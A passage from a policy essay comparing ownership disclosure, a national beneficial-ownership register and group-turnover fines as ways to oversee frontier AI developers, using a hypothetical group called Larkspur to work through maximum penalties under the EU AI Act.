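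Disclosing ownership costs a developer little. It already knows its main owners and can update a form in a few hours, though it must also pay a share of the cost of running New York's AI office. The penalty for not filing, or for leaving false information uncorrected, is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. That is too small to deter a company with more than $500 million in revenue, although the ban on operating without a current statement could matter more.

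Disclosure doesn't change the company's structure, so it can't weaken a useful separation between entities. The stronger objection to disclosure is that a list of owners doesn't show whether the developer tested its models. The list can do little more than help an official decide whom to question.

### A national register of owners

A general register of company owners might reveal more, because it could include obscure companies that never train a model. The Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021, required many American companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury, meaning people who own or control at least 25% of a company or exercise substantial control over it. That definition is better than New York's because it includes people who have power but own few shares.

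In March 2025 the Treasury exempted all domestic companies from the reporting requirement. The exemption covered more than 99% of the entities that previously had to report, according to GAO's *Corporate Transparency* (2026). The Treasury said it had reconsidered whether the information was worth the burden on businesses. GAO recommended that the Treasury identify ways to address the resulting gaps, but the Treasury disagreed.

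The exemption probably made little difference to the oversight of frontier AI developers, because the original law already exempted listed companies, large operating companies, tax-exempt organisations and some of their subsidiaries. Larkspur Holdings would have been exempt as a large company, and its wholly owned subsidiaries probably would have been too. OpenAI's nonprofit parent would have been exempt as a charity.

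The register could have been useful for small companies on the edge of a group. The company through which Anthropic's founders hold their voting share might have had to report, as might a new company with no staff that owned chips and rented them to a private developer. A regulator could have asked the Treasury for the name of whoever controlled those chips. State records often list a company's officers or managers, who may not be the people in control.

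It is hard to judge how useful the register would have become. Open Ownership, a nonprofit that campaigns for such registers, notes in its *Comment on the United States Corporate Transparency Act interim final rule 2025* (2025) that about 100 federal employees made 1,700 searches during a trial of about six months or less. At that time, fewer than a fifth of the expected 32 million companies had reported. The searches show that investigators wanted the information, but not whether it helped them solve cases.

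Tens of millions of small businesses would have borne the cost of a national register, and almost none of them have anything to do with AI. Open Ownership argues that the Treasury could have reduced that burden by using shorter forms for simple companies and information the government already had. This is a good answer to the Treasury on financial crime, but a national register is poorly suited to AI safety. Requiring a few large developers to name the owners of every company that supplies their chips or holds their models would reveal more at far lower cost.

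Someone needs to check an ownership register, because any ownership form can contain lies. In the BCCI case, the Federal Reserve asked who was behind the purchase of an American bank, and respectable lawyers gave it false answers.

### Fines based on group turnover

A fine based on the whole group's turnover (its total sales) gives the group a financial reason to obey. EU competition law lets the European Commission fine an "undertaking", an economic unit that can include several companies, up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. If a parent owns all or nearly all of a subsidiary, EU courts presume that the parent controls the subsidiary's conduct and can make both pay the fine.

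The EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation, uses the same idea for its largest fines, which can reach 4% of worldwide turnover or €20 million, whichever is higher. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled, in a case about the Danish furniture chain ILVA, that the maximum depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking, not just that of the company that broke the law.

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of "their" worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. That wording is less clear than the competition rule, because the provider could be one company or the whole group. Suppose Larkspur grows until customers pay it $20 billion a year, and Access passes $1 billion of that to Research in licence fees. The maximum fine is about $30 million if Research is the provider and only its own turnover counts,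 but $600 million if the group's turnover counts. The court's approach to privacy fines gives the Commission a good argument for the larger figure, although this part of the AI Act, unlike privacy law, doesn't refer to an "undertaking".

A clear group-wide rule would stop Larkspur from reducing its exposure by assigning the legal duties to a company with little revenue. It would also make fines large enough to matter. New York and California can fine a large developer at most $1 million for a first violation, which would be 0.005% of Larkspur's sales in this example.

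A turnover-based fine costs law-abiding developers very little, but it can be unfair between groups. The maximum fine for a mistake at Google DeepMind would depend mainly on Google's advertising sales, while an independent laboratory that made the same mistake would face a much lower maximum. Officials can reduce this unfairness by using turnover only to set the maximum and basing the actual fine on the harm and the conduct. A laboratory with billions of dollars from investors but no sales would face a maximum of zero if it depended on turnover alone, so it is useful that the maximum cannot fall below €15 million. A maximum based on spending would suit such a laboratory better.

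Group fines could also change how companies organise themselves. A parent whose entire turnover counts towards a fine has a good reason to supervise its laboratory more closely, but also a reason to prefer a large minority stake to outright ownership. Microsoft has such a stake in OpenAI, so its turnover would probably not count towards a fine on OpenAI. If other technology companies copied that arrangement to limit their exposure to fines, there would be more of the partnerships that competition authorities have found hardest to classify.
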